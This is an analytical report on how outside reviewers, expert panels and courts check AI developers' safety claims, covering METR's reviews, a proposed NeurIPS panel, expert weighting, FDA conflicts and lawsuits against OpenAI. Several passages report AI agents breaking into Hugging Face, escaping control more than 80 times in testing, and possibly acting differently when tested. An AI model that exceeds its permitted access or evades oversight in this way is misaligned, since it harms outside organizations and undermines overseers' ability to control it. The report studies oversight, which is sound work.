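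Readers could compare METR's reasoning with the public version of the risk report, though they could not do the same with the OpenAI transcripts. But they could not check one of METR's most worrying points, because it relied on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic then gave METR much more access. According to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the company announced on October 15 that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis but kept the right to redact non-public information.

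The new terms produced a sharper conclusion. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from AI speeding up AI research had been low for the models of mid-July, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold for that risk.

The public saw less of the evidence this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released the same day, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

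| | Break-in at Hugging Face (August) | Misalignment at Anthropic (October) | AI research at Anthropic (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Messages and about 1,300 transcripts | Anthropic's internal report | Internal report and extensive other data |
| Developer's control over publication | Could redact non-public information | Could veto or redact | Could redact non-public information |
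| What the developer removed | Most direct quotations and some figures | Nothing | Most of the most informative evidence |

A lack of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness. In October Anthropic removed nothing from the review, but METR had seen little confidential material beyond the report itself. In November the reviewers were better informed, but their readers had to trust them more.

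Outside review can be useful even before the reviewers reach any conclusions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the company's July search for break-ins by its own models had missed. The set contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million and found no others of similar severity.

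A review can also lead a developer to revise its argument. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's previous risk report in May, it published both an original and an updated version of its review, because it expected Anthropic to change the report. Each version had an appendix on how the two differed.

### A proposed panel for NeurIPS

Both developers could decide whether METR would examine their evidence. In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues proposed in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that a conference should instead make review a condition of publication.

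The proposal covers papers arguing that an advanced model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or suitable for release. Authors would normally have to publish the prompts, code and scoring rules behind such a claim. If publication would be dangerous, perhaps because the prompts concern biological weapons, they would show the material to a confidential panel instead. If even that were impossible, they could still mention the result, but not use it to argue that the model was safe to release.

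The panel would have five to seven members serving three-year terms. Academics would be eligible if they had received no funding from a leading AI developer in the past 24 months. Staff of national AI safety institutes would also be eligible. Industry researchers could advise on particular papers but not vote. In its pilot phase, the panel would review at most five papers per conference cycle.

The proposal is inconsistent about groups like METR. Its main text limits membership to academics and staff of national institutes, but an appendix also admits researchers from outside evaluation organizations if no single leading developer supplies most of their organization's funding. Under that rule, an organization that got 40% of its money from each of two developers would qualify. Its staff would presumably have to recuse themselves from papers by either developer, because members must withdraw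 if they have had a funding relationship with the submitting organization within 24 months.

Members would also have to withdraw if they had co-authored work with the submitters within five years, held substantial shares in the organization, or had a close relative working there. These strict rules would be hard to combine with anonymous review, because members who did not know who wrote the paper could not identify their own conflicts. Someone outside the panel would have to check the authors against the members. Even then, anyone who followed the field closely might recognize a developer's model from its test results.

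The panel would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words with each paper. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example in which the panel accepts a claim that a model falls below a threshold for help with weapons, but adds three caveats. The automated grader disagreed with human graders about 8% of the time, the developer had not tested the model as an agent, and nobody had checked whether the model behaved differently when it recognized a test. A regulator would learn much more from those caveats than from a bare verdict of "safe". The statement would have to name any members who withdrew, but it would not have to include a vote count or dissenting opinions.

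Authors could appeal through the conference's existing process, with an extra round of panel discussion if they disagreed about how much they had to disclose. Each confidential review would take place at a host institution, such as a national safety institute. Authors would have seven days to ask for a different host because of a conflict of interest, a past dispute with the host, or practical problems such as legal limits on moving data. The conference's senior program committee would make the final decision. These procedures protect authors from an unfair panel but don't help a member of the public who thinks the panel was too lenient.

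The workload would limit how deeply the panel could examine each paper. The proposal estimates 40 to 60 hours of work per paper, or roughly 6 to 12 hours for each member. That is enough time to judge whether a test supports a claim, but probably not enough to repeat a large test or search thousands of transcripts for something the authors missed.

### How much depends on the developer's consent

| | EU scientific panel | METR | Proposed NeurIPS panel |
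|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | European Commission | The developer invites it | The conference |
| Access to evidence | Through the AI Office, which can demand it | Whatever the developer agrees to share | What authors submit in order to publish |
| Effect of a ruling | AI Office may investigate | No legal effect | Authors may have to weaken the claim, or the conference may reject the paper |
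| How a developer can avoid it | By staying out of the EU market | By refusing or ending access | By publishing elsewhere |

METR's position is the least secure. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared embedded outside evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison holds for the access evaluators get but not for their power, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

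Anthropic might never use its power to expel METR. Doing so after a critical review would hurt Anthropic's reputation, and METR could tell the public what had happened. This gives METR some leverage, but only while customers, lawmakers or employees are watching.

Because reviews depend on developers' consent, developers also influence which cases outsiders see. A developer that expects an embarrassing result can decline a review, delay it or define the question narrowly. Reviews of the companies that volunteer may therefore make the industry look safer than it is. More skilled reviewers would not solve this problem, because they would still see only the cases developers chose to show them.

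The NeurIPS panel would also depend on consent, since a company could avoid it by publishing its safety claims on its own website, as developers often do already. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the prestige of peer review, and that if a company can't share its evidence even in confidence, readers learn something about the claim. This reply is plausible for a company trying to impress other scientists, but less convincing for one that only needs to persuade customers or wants to release a model next week.

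A regulator with legal powers doesn't need a developer's invitation, but it still needs people to examine the evidence. The AI Office is trying to make better use of outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where the office discussed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should be free of managerial, financial or operational influence from the developer. METR's investigation at OpenAI would be hard to judge by that standard, because METR accepted no fee, but OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine and supplied the computing access.

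Even a panel with full access and independence would need someone to tell it how much risk is too much. For example, Anthropic set an early-warning threshold, and METR could judge whether Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed it.

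## How accurate and how independent expert panels have been

The panels that now examine AI developers are too new to have a track record. Better evidence comes from other fields, where researchers have tested experts on questions with known answers and compared drug advisers' votes with their financial ties. Experts differ widely in how well they judge their own uncertainty, and testing them first usually helps a panel. Advisers with financial ties vote more favorably in some cases, though seldom by enough to change a committee's decision. Experts on AI risk are harder to test because few of the important questions have answers yet, and independent ones are harder to find because developers employ much of the field.

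### Cooke's classical model

A panel can weight its members by performance only if someone has measured their performance. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a widely used way of doing this in the 1980s. His classical model tests experts on *seed questions* from their own field, to which the organizer knows the answers and the experts don't. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, specialists answered seed questions and forecast food prices.

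The model works in five steps:

1. *Questions.* For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the low value, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 5% chance of exceeding the high one.
2. *Calibration.* The organizer counts how many true answers fell into each of the four intervals these values create. A well-calibrated expert would have about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of them there.
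3. *Informativeness.* The organizer measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. Someone who gives enormous ranges can be well calibrated and still tell the panel very little.
4. *Weights.* The organizer multiplies the two scores. As *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) explains, experts who perform below a set threshold get no weight at all.
5. *Combination.* The panel's answer to each real question is the weighted average of its members' probability distributions.

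The calibration score comes from a statistical test. If $r_i$ is the share of answers that should fall into interval i, $s_i$ is the share that did, and q is the number of seed questions, then

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{r_i}, \qquad C = \Pr\left(\chi^2_3 \geq 2qD\right)$$

D measures the mismatch between the two sets of shares. C is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

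Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions. Two of the true answers fall outside Ana's ranges, four outside Ben's and six outside Carol's, in each case half above and half below. The other true answers are split evenly above and below each expert's middle values. For Ana, D is about 0.044, so 2qD is 0.89 and C is 0.83. The informativeness scores here are invented, and the calibration cutoff is 0.05.

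| | Ana | Ben | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers outside the expert's range | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Informativeness | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Final weight | 80% | 20% | 0 |

Ben's ranges are twice as informative as Ana's, but his calibration score is only about an eighth of hers. Overconfidence lowers an expert's overall score far more than narrow ranges can raise it.

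The three now estimate the chance that AI agents will break into more than 100 organizations next year. Ana says 10%, Ben 40% and Carol 70%. Equal weights give 40%, while Cooke's weights give 16%. A regulator might act on 40% but not on 16%, so it matters whether ten seed questions are enough to distinguish Ana's forecasting skill from Carol's.

### Do the weights help on new questions?

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early comparison by Cooke and Louis Goossens in which performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases and beat the single best expert in most cases. But Cooke and Goossens scored the results with the same formula and seed questions that had set the weights, which probably biased the comparison in favor of performance weights.

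A fairer test sets the weights using some of the seed questions and scores the panel on the rest. In 2008, Robert Clemen ran a version of this test on 14 studies, and performance weights scored better than equal weights in nine. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favorable to performance weights would occur about one time in five.

Abigail Colson and Cooke ran a larger test in 2017, using 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights scored better in 26 of the 33 studies, which chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand tries. The advantage came from informativeness, meaning that the performance-weighted panels gave much narrower ranges. On new questions, they were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted panels. Someone who mainly wants to avoid being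 surprised by a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the equally weighted panels' wider ranges.

Cooke, Deniz Marti and Thomas Mazzuchi (2021) later analyzed about 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They shuffled experts between panels at random and found that luck could not explain the differences in performance. This is probably the best evidence that some experts are better than others at this task.

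The method's inventor took part in both of the larger tests, and all the tests measured success on additional seed questions rather than on the questions the panels had met to answer. Seed questions with related answers also pose a statistical problem, because ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated ones. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction.

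Equal weights are practical because nobody has to decide how to set them, as Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) point out in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*. They also do well when the whole panel is good. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's method to a panel of language models and found that majority votes and simple averages, which weight every member equally, were competitive while all the models were strong but became fragile once unreliable models joined. Seed questions are therefore most useful when an organizer can't be sure that credentials have kept weak judges out.

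### Seed questions for AI risk

AI developers know many things that outsiders don't, which makes seed questions easier to write. Before METR published its report on the Hugging Face break-in, an organizer could have asked a panel how many agents had joined the attack, or what share of the transcripts contained disguised commands. Anthropic could have asked how many more break-ins its wider search of transcripts would find.

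Anyone who had worked on those investigations would already know the answers, so the organizer would have to keep them off the panel or write other questions for them. The developer would also have to release the answers, and could choose ones that made its own staff look good. Ten questions about one incident would be closely related, so an expert who had correctly guessed that the attack was large would probably do well on most of them.

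The larger difficulty is that someone could predict test results very well and have no special insight into whether a model will cause mass casualties. Climate scientists face a similar problem. In 2013, Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall used the classical model to estimate how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels, and nobody can check most of those estimates for decades.

Seed questions can't reveal dishonesty either, because Cooke's scores measure only skill. An employee of a developer might answer all ten honestly, earn a high weight, and then slant her answer to the one question that affects her employer.

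### What experts' AI forecasts show

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament in 2022 in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on other forecasting questions) forecast near-term events and estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

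The institute checked the near-term forecasts in 2025 and found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the superforecasters and the specialists. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

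The institute found little relationship between how accurate people had been in the near term and how much risk they saw in the long term. Weighting forecasters by their records would therefore probably have left most of the dispute about extinction unresolved.

Experts can also contradict themselves. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who on average gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so a panel's answer might depend on how its question is worded.

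### Agreement among AI safety researchers

When nobody can check the answers, researchers often measure whether experts agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety research proposals written by an AI model. Groups of four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

Before the discussion, researchers preferred the same proposal about 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterward, agreement rose to 68% for judgments they reported making with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two people in the other discussion pair, so the increase can't be explained just by people giving in to their partners. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal, and a panel that votes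 without discussion would leave those misreadings uncorrected.

To make a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which the scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that a human researcher would match the preferred answer in 77% of these. The figure was 83% for the 50 comparisons where another researcher had scored both proposals. The best AI model in the August test, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the preferred answer in 60%.

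The 77% applies to cases that Baig and colleagues selected because someone had a clear and confident preference. Experts ruling on a close dispute would probably agree less often, and they would also want more time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion.

Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that the researchers were right. But disagreement does limit how accurate they can be. When two judges differ on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they differ on 23% of questions, their average accuracy can't exceed 88.5%. It could be as low as 11.5% if they are both wrong whenever they agree. If their errors were independent and each was right more often than not, 77% agreement would imply that each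 was right about 87% of the time. But researchers who have read the same papers and worked in the same few organizations are unlikely to make independent errors.

Researchers agreed 53% of the time before the discussion, so their first impressions were at most 76.5% accurate on average, whatever the right answers were. Because it sets this limit, the pre-discussion agreement figure is the more informative of the two.

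### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are probably the best-measured expert panels. The agency convenes outside specialists to discuss a drug in public, and they usually vote on questions such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Each member's vote is on the record. The FDA then makes its own decision.

The FDA usually agrees with its advisory committees. Daval and colleagues (2023) found that the agency's actions matched 262 of 298 committee votes between 2010 and 2021, or 88%. The FDA approved drugs after 97% of favorable votes, but withheld approval after only 67% of unfavorable ones. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the FDA disagreed with its committees 22% of the time from 2008 to 2015, and that it was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases. The two studies' results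 conflict on whether the agency tends to be more lenient or stricter than its advisers. The studies may have classified some cases differently, such as drugs that the agency first refused and later approved.

In one well-known case, the FDA and its advisory committee disagreed about aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, ten committee members voted that a single positive trial was not enough to show that the drug worked, one was uncertain, and none voted in its favor. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three committee members resigned. Biogen, the drug's maker, abandoned it in 2024.

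A high rate of agreement shows that the committees have influence, or at least that they see things as the agency does. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because FDA staff analyze the company's data and present their conclusions at the meeting. The committee and the agency therefore rely on much of the same evidence and could easily make the same mistake.

### Financial ties and votes

Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 meetings of FDA drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant disclosed a conflict of interest, but only 1% of members had to step aside because of one. Some kinds of conflict were weakly associated with votes in a drug's favor. Excluding the conflicted members' votes would have made the results slightly worse for most drugs, but would not have changed the majority at any meeting.

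Such a meeting took place in February 2005, only weeks after the period they studied. A committee voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx, a painkiller its maker had withdrawn because it raised the risk of heart attacks, could return to the market. The New York Times reported that ten of the 32 advisers had ties to companies that made such painkillers, and that nine of those ten had voted for Vioxx's return. Without those ten advisers, the committee would have voted 14 to 8 against it.

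Pham-Kanter (2014) compared the votes of nearly 1,400 advisers from 1997 to 2011 by the kind of ties they had to companies. A typical adviser had about a 52% chance of voting for the company's position. The chance was 63% for advisers with financial ties only to that company, and 84% for those who served on its advisory board and no competitor's. Advisers with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias.

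These results are compatible. If three members of a committee of eleven sat on the company's advisory board, Pham-Kanter's figures imply about one extra favorable vote on average. One vote wouldn't change a nine-to-two outcome, and most committee votes are not very close, but it could decide a vote as close as the one on Vioxx. An organizer can't tell in advance which cases will be close, but the close ones are likely to be those with the most difficult evidence.

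The figures don't prove that money changed anyone's mind, since a company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already like its drugs. But the panel would be biased either way, so the cause may not matter much to someone deciding whether to seat such a person.

The finding about multiple ties may not apply to AI, even though many AI researchers have worked with more than one developer. Competing drugmakers have opposed interests because approval of one company's drug can take sales from another's, but AI developers often have interests in common. For example, a lenient ruling on what counts as a safety incident would spare every developer the same reporting duties, so an adviser with ties to three developers might be more biased on that question than an adviser with ties to only one.

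Researchers could measure bias at the FDA because the agency publishes votes and conflicts of interest for hundreds of similar decisions, but no AI panel has a comparable record.

### Conflicts on the UN's AI panel

The United Nations General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts, in August 2025. The panel's first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, appeared on September 21, 2026, and examined the Hugging Face break-in. The panel concluded that stopping the attack did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents, and raised the concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

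Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies it was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

A tie through a shared donor is less direct than a salary or a seat on an advisory board, and none of the FDA studies measured anything like it. It is also unclear which way such a tie would sway the panel. The brief criticized OpenAI, finding that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. But a donor may care about a particular kind of risk as well as a particular company, and could influence which dangers experts study without asking them to be lenient toward anyone.

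Critics had raised the issue before the report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argued in July that the panel had not explained how it secures and demonstrates its independence. The governments that created the panel are partly at fault. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that they could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel would get its rules of procedure. The UN-backed scientific bodies on climate and biodiversity each have an assembly of member states that decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

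According to *Panel Members*, the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI come from the private sector as well as universities, governments and civil society, so excluding everyone with industry experience would have produced a different panel.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside experts also depend on people inside a company being willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of it.

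The two sides disagree about why. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it.

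OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information, but it has not published the details. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company added that each had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests that contact with the group was at least part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

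Both accounts could be partly true. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, says that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies as it went along. Under those conditions, an employee could believe he was following the rules while a manager sincerely believed he was breaking them. Outsiders can't say who is right without knowing what Korbak told METR.

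Whoever is right, other employees have good reason to say less if they can't tell which conversations with METR might get them fired. A reviewer may then never learn which logs to ask for.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. But OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, and on November 16 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz argues that the pilot program still falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes it as much more restrictive than promised.

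### Losing bias or losing knowledge

The careers of the three show how small the pool of experts is. Korbak worked at Anthropic before OpenAI. Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute between two periods at OpenAI. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which is now one of OpenAI's four outside assessors. A rule that excluded anyone with recent ties to a developer would have kept all three off a panel, and the panel would have lost much of what they knew about monitoring advanced models.

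The FDA has faced the same problem. A study it commissioned from the consulting firm Eastern Research Group in 2007 found that advisers with greater expertise were more likely to have needed waivers for financial ties. The firm doubted that the agency could easily find equally expert replacements without such ties. The FDA can search among thousands of university doctors, but far fewer people have studied the inner workings of an unreleased AI model, and nearly all of them have worked for or with its developer.

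If five outsiders vote on whether a model is safe, and each is independently right 65% of the time, their majority is right 76% of the time. Replacing two of them with honest insiders who are right 90% of the time raises that to 91%. But if the two insiders always vote "safe", the panel catches an unsafe model only when all three outsiders object, which happens 27% of the time. For unsafe models, including the insiders improves accuracy only if they are honest in at least 77% of cases.

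The panel could instead let insiders explain the evidence without voting, as the proposal for NeurIPS would do with industry researchers. If their explanations raised each outsider's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the outsiders' errors stayed independent, the majority would be right 90% of the time, almost as often as with two honest insiders voting. But a misleading explanation could push all five outsiders toward the same mistake, so they would need to see the developer's logs themselves and have help reading them from someone without ties to the company.

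## How courts decide whether an AI system was safe

A court can order an AI developer to hand over its logs, while an expert panel usually has to ask for them. But a judge rules on whether the defendant broke a legal duty and, in most private suits, whether the breach harmed the person suing, so the case usually begins after something has gone wrong. Judges seldom rule on whether the AI system is safe.

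### What the law asks

OpenAI faces accusations under at least five kinds of law, and each turns the question of safety into a different one.

| Law | What a court would decide | Who has accused OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition | Did it act unlawfully, unfairly or deceptively? | California |
| Public nuisance | Did it interfere unreasonably with rights the public shares? | California, Florida |
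| Consumer protection | Did it mislead people about ChatGPT's safety? | Florida and eight other states |
| Negligence | Did it fail to take reasonable care, and did that cause harm? | Florida, private plaintiffs |
| SB 53 | Did it publish and report what the law requires, and follow its own safety framework? | The Midas Project |

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. A judge could uphold the second allegation by comparing what OpenAI said with what it did, without deciding how dangerous the models were.

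The nuisance claim comes closer to requiring a judgment about safety. In California, a public nuisance must be both substantial and unreasonable, and courts decide whether it is unreasonable by weighing the gravity of the harm against the social value of the conduct. A judge might have to compare the benefits of testing how well AI models can hack with the danger to everyone who uses the internet. The reach of nuisance law is uncertain. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, but California's courts had already upheld one against makers of lead paint.

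OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). California has not yet proved any of its allegations.

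In a negligence case, it would not be enough for OpenAI to show that its rivals behaved the same way. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 ruling against the owner of a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later put the idea as a formula. A defendant is negligent if

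$$B < PL$$

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a better-sealed test environment would have cost $2 million, and a breakout would do $100 million of damage. If the chance of a breakout was 5%, the expected loss was $5 million and the developer should have paid for the precaution. If the chance was 1%, the expected loss was only $1 million. The outcome depends on a probability that AI experts would dispute.

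Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary standards already carry some legal weight, because a court can use them as evidence of reasonable practice. A developer that ignores a well-known standard on managing AI risk could struggle to justify doing so, even if no law required it to comply.

The suits over ChatGPT mostly concern harm to its users. On October 14, attorneys general in eight states accused OpenAI of misleading consumers about the chatbot, which they say reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice. These allegations are also unproven. OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted policies that apply to the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states also want to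 restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. A judge would have to assess systems that do not exist yet to grant that request.

Under SB 53, a court would decide a much simpler question, which is whether the developer followed its own published framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. According to Forlini, OpenAI then released three models, among them GPT-6 Astra, without assigning any tiers. The Midas Project says this broke the law. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complied, and that the framework explains how its older safety policy, which it did apply to the models, meets regulators' requirements. That policy has no assessment for loss of control. A court could settle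 the dispute by reading the documents, but its ruling would not show whether Astra is likely to escape anyone's control. A developer that violated a demanding framework could still run a safer laboratory than a developer that fully complied with a weak one.

### Who may sue

A private plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant injured her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman, suing as Jane Doe, who says the chatbot fed the delusions of a man later charged with making bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. She had reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she says it took no action. Her claims include negligence and defective design. To win on negligence, she would have to show that OpenAI's failures contributed to her injury, and OpenAI could argue that the man would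 have done the same without ChatGPT.

Most people exposed to the risk of an AI catastrophe could not sue over it. If a developer's carelessness raises everyone's chance of dying by one in a thousand, nobody can yet point to an injury. An attorney general can sue on the public's behalf without showing an injury.

Under SB 53, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, recoverable "only by the Attorney General". The Midas Project can publish its analysis and urge Attorney General Bonta to act, but it cannot ask a judge to impose the fine. Bonta's November suit does not seek that penalty, since Rijo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*, lists only two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. The rule prevents a flood of weak lawsuits, but it also lets one elected official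 decide whether a court hears the accusation.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a leading developer. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations. If a court found exactly three, it could impose at most $3 million.

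The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but a court has more discretion over what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the two OpenAI entities would owe at most $400,000 in total. In an earlier case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, California's courts counted misleading communications and found more than 100,000 violations of the same law. If both OpenAI entities were liable for 100,000 violations each, they could owe $500 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, and those orders could matter more than the penalties.

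### Forcing a developer to disclose

After someone files a suit, the case enters discovery, when each side can demand documents, send the other written questions and question witnesses under oath. If a company refuses, a judge can order it to comply and punish it if it still doesn't. Companies must also preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit.

An attorney general can start collecting evidence before filing suit. California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 30, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He sued 47 days later. In the complaint, he says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI had already given far more evidence to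 METR, which had no legal power to demand it.

Even so, OpenAI told the attorney general's office during the investigation that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Rijo points out that the state's press release called the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", while the complaint describes only some of the 80 losses of control as attacks on outsiders.

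Discovery in the lawsuit should reach further than the subpoena, because a judge will supervise it. But OpenAI can still withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, which may include parts of an internal investigation. It can also ask the judge to keep trade secrets under seal. If the judge agrees, the attorney general's experts might read the logs while other researchers, and the companies that might be attacked next, learn very little from them.

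### Screening the experts

Judges need help to understand such logs, and in US courts each side usually hires its own experts. Before an expert testifies, the other side can ask the judge to exclude her. Federal judges and those in most states apply a test from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. The judge considers questions such as these:

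- Can anyone test the expert's theory or method, and has anyone done so?
- Have other experts reviewed it for publication?
- How often does it give wrong answers?
- Do standards control how people use it?
- Do specialists in the field generally accept it?

No single answer is decisive. Since a 2023 amendment, the federal rules have required the side offering an expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable. California's state courts do not use Daubert, but their judges can also exclude speculative opinions, and new scientific techniques must be generally accepted. Similar arguments over expert testimony are therefore likely in Bonta's case.

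Suppose an expert classifies the agents' messages and testifies that 700 agents joined the Hugging Face attack. Another expert can repeat the classification and measure its error rate. Now suppose a second witness testifies that OpenAI's testing creates a 3% annual chance of a catastrophic escape. Nobody knows how often such estimates are wrong, and researchers have no settled method for making them. A judge could easily admit the first witness's testimony and exclude the second's.

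Excluding expert testimony usually hurts the side that has to prove its case. Risinger (2000) found that defendants brought nearly 90% of the challenges to experts in federal civil cases and won about two-thirds of them. When a field is too young to have reliable methods, a plaintiff may lose for lack of admissible evidence even if the danger is real.

Judges may also apply the test poorly. Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges and found that only about one in twenty clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. A similar share understood error rates. Most did understand peer review and general acceptance, which require less knowledge of statistics.

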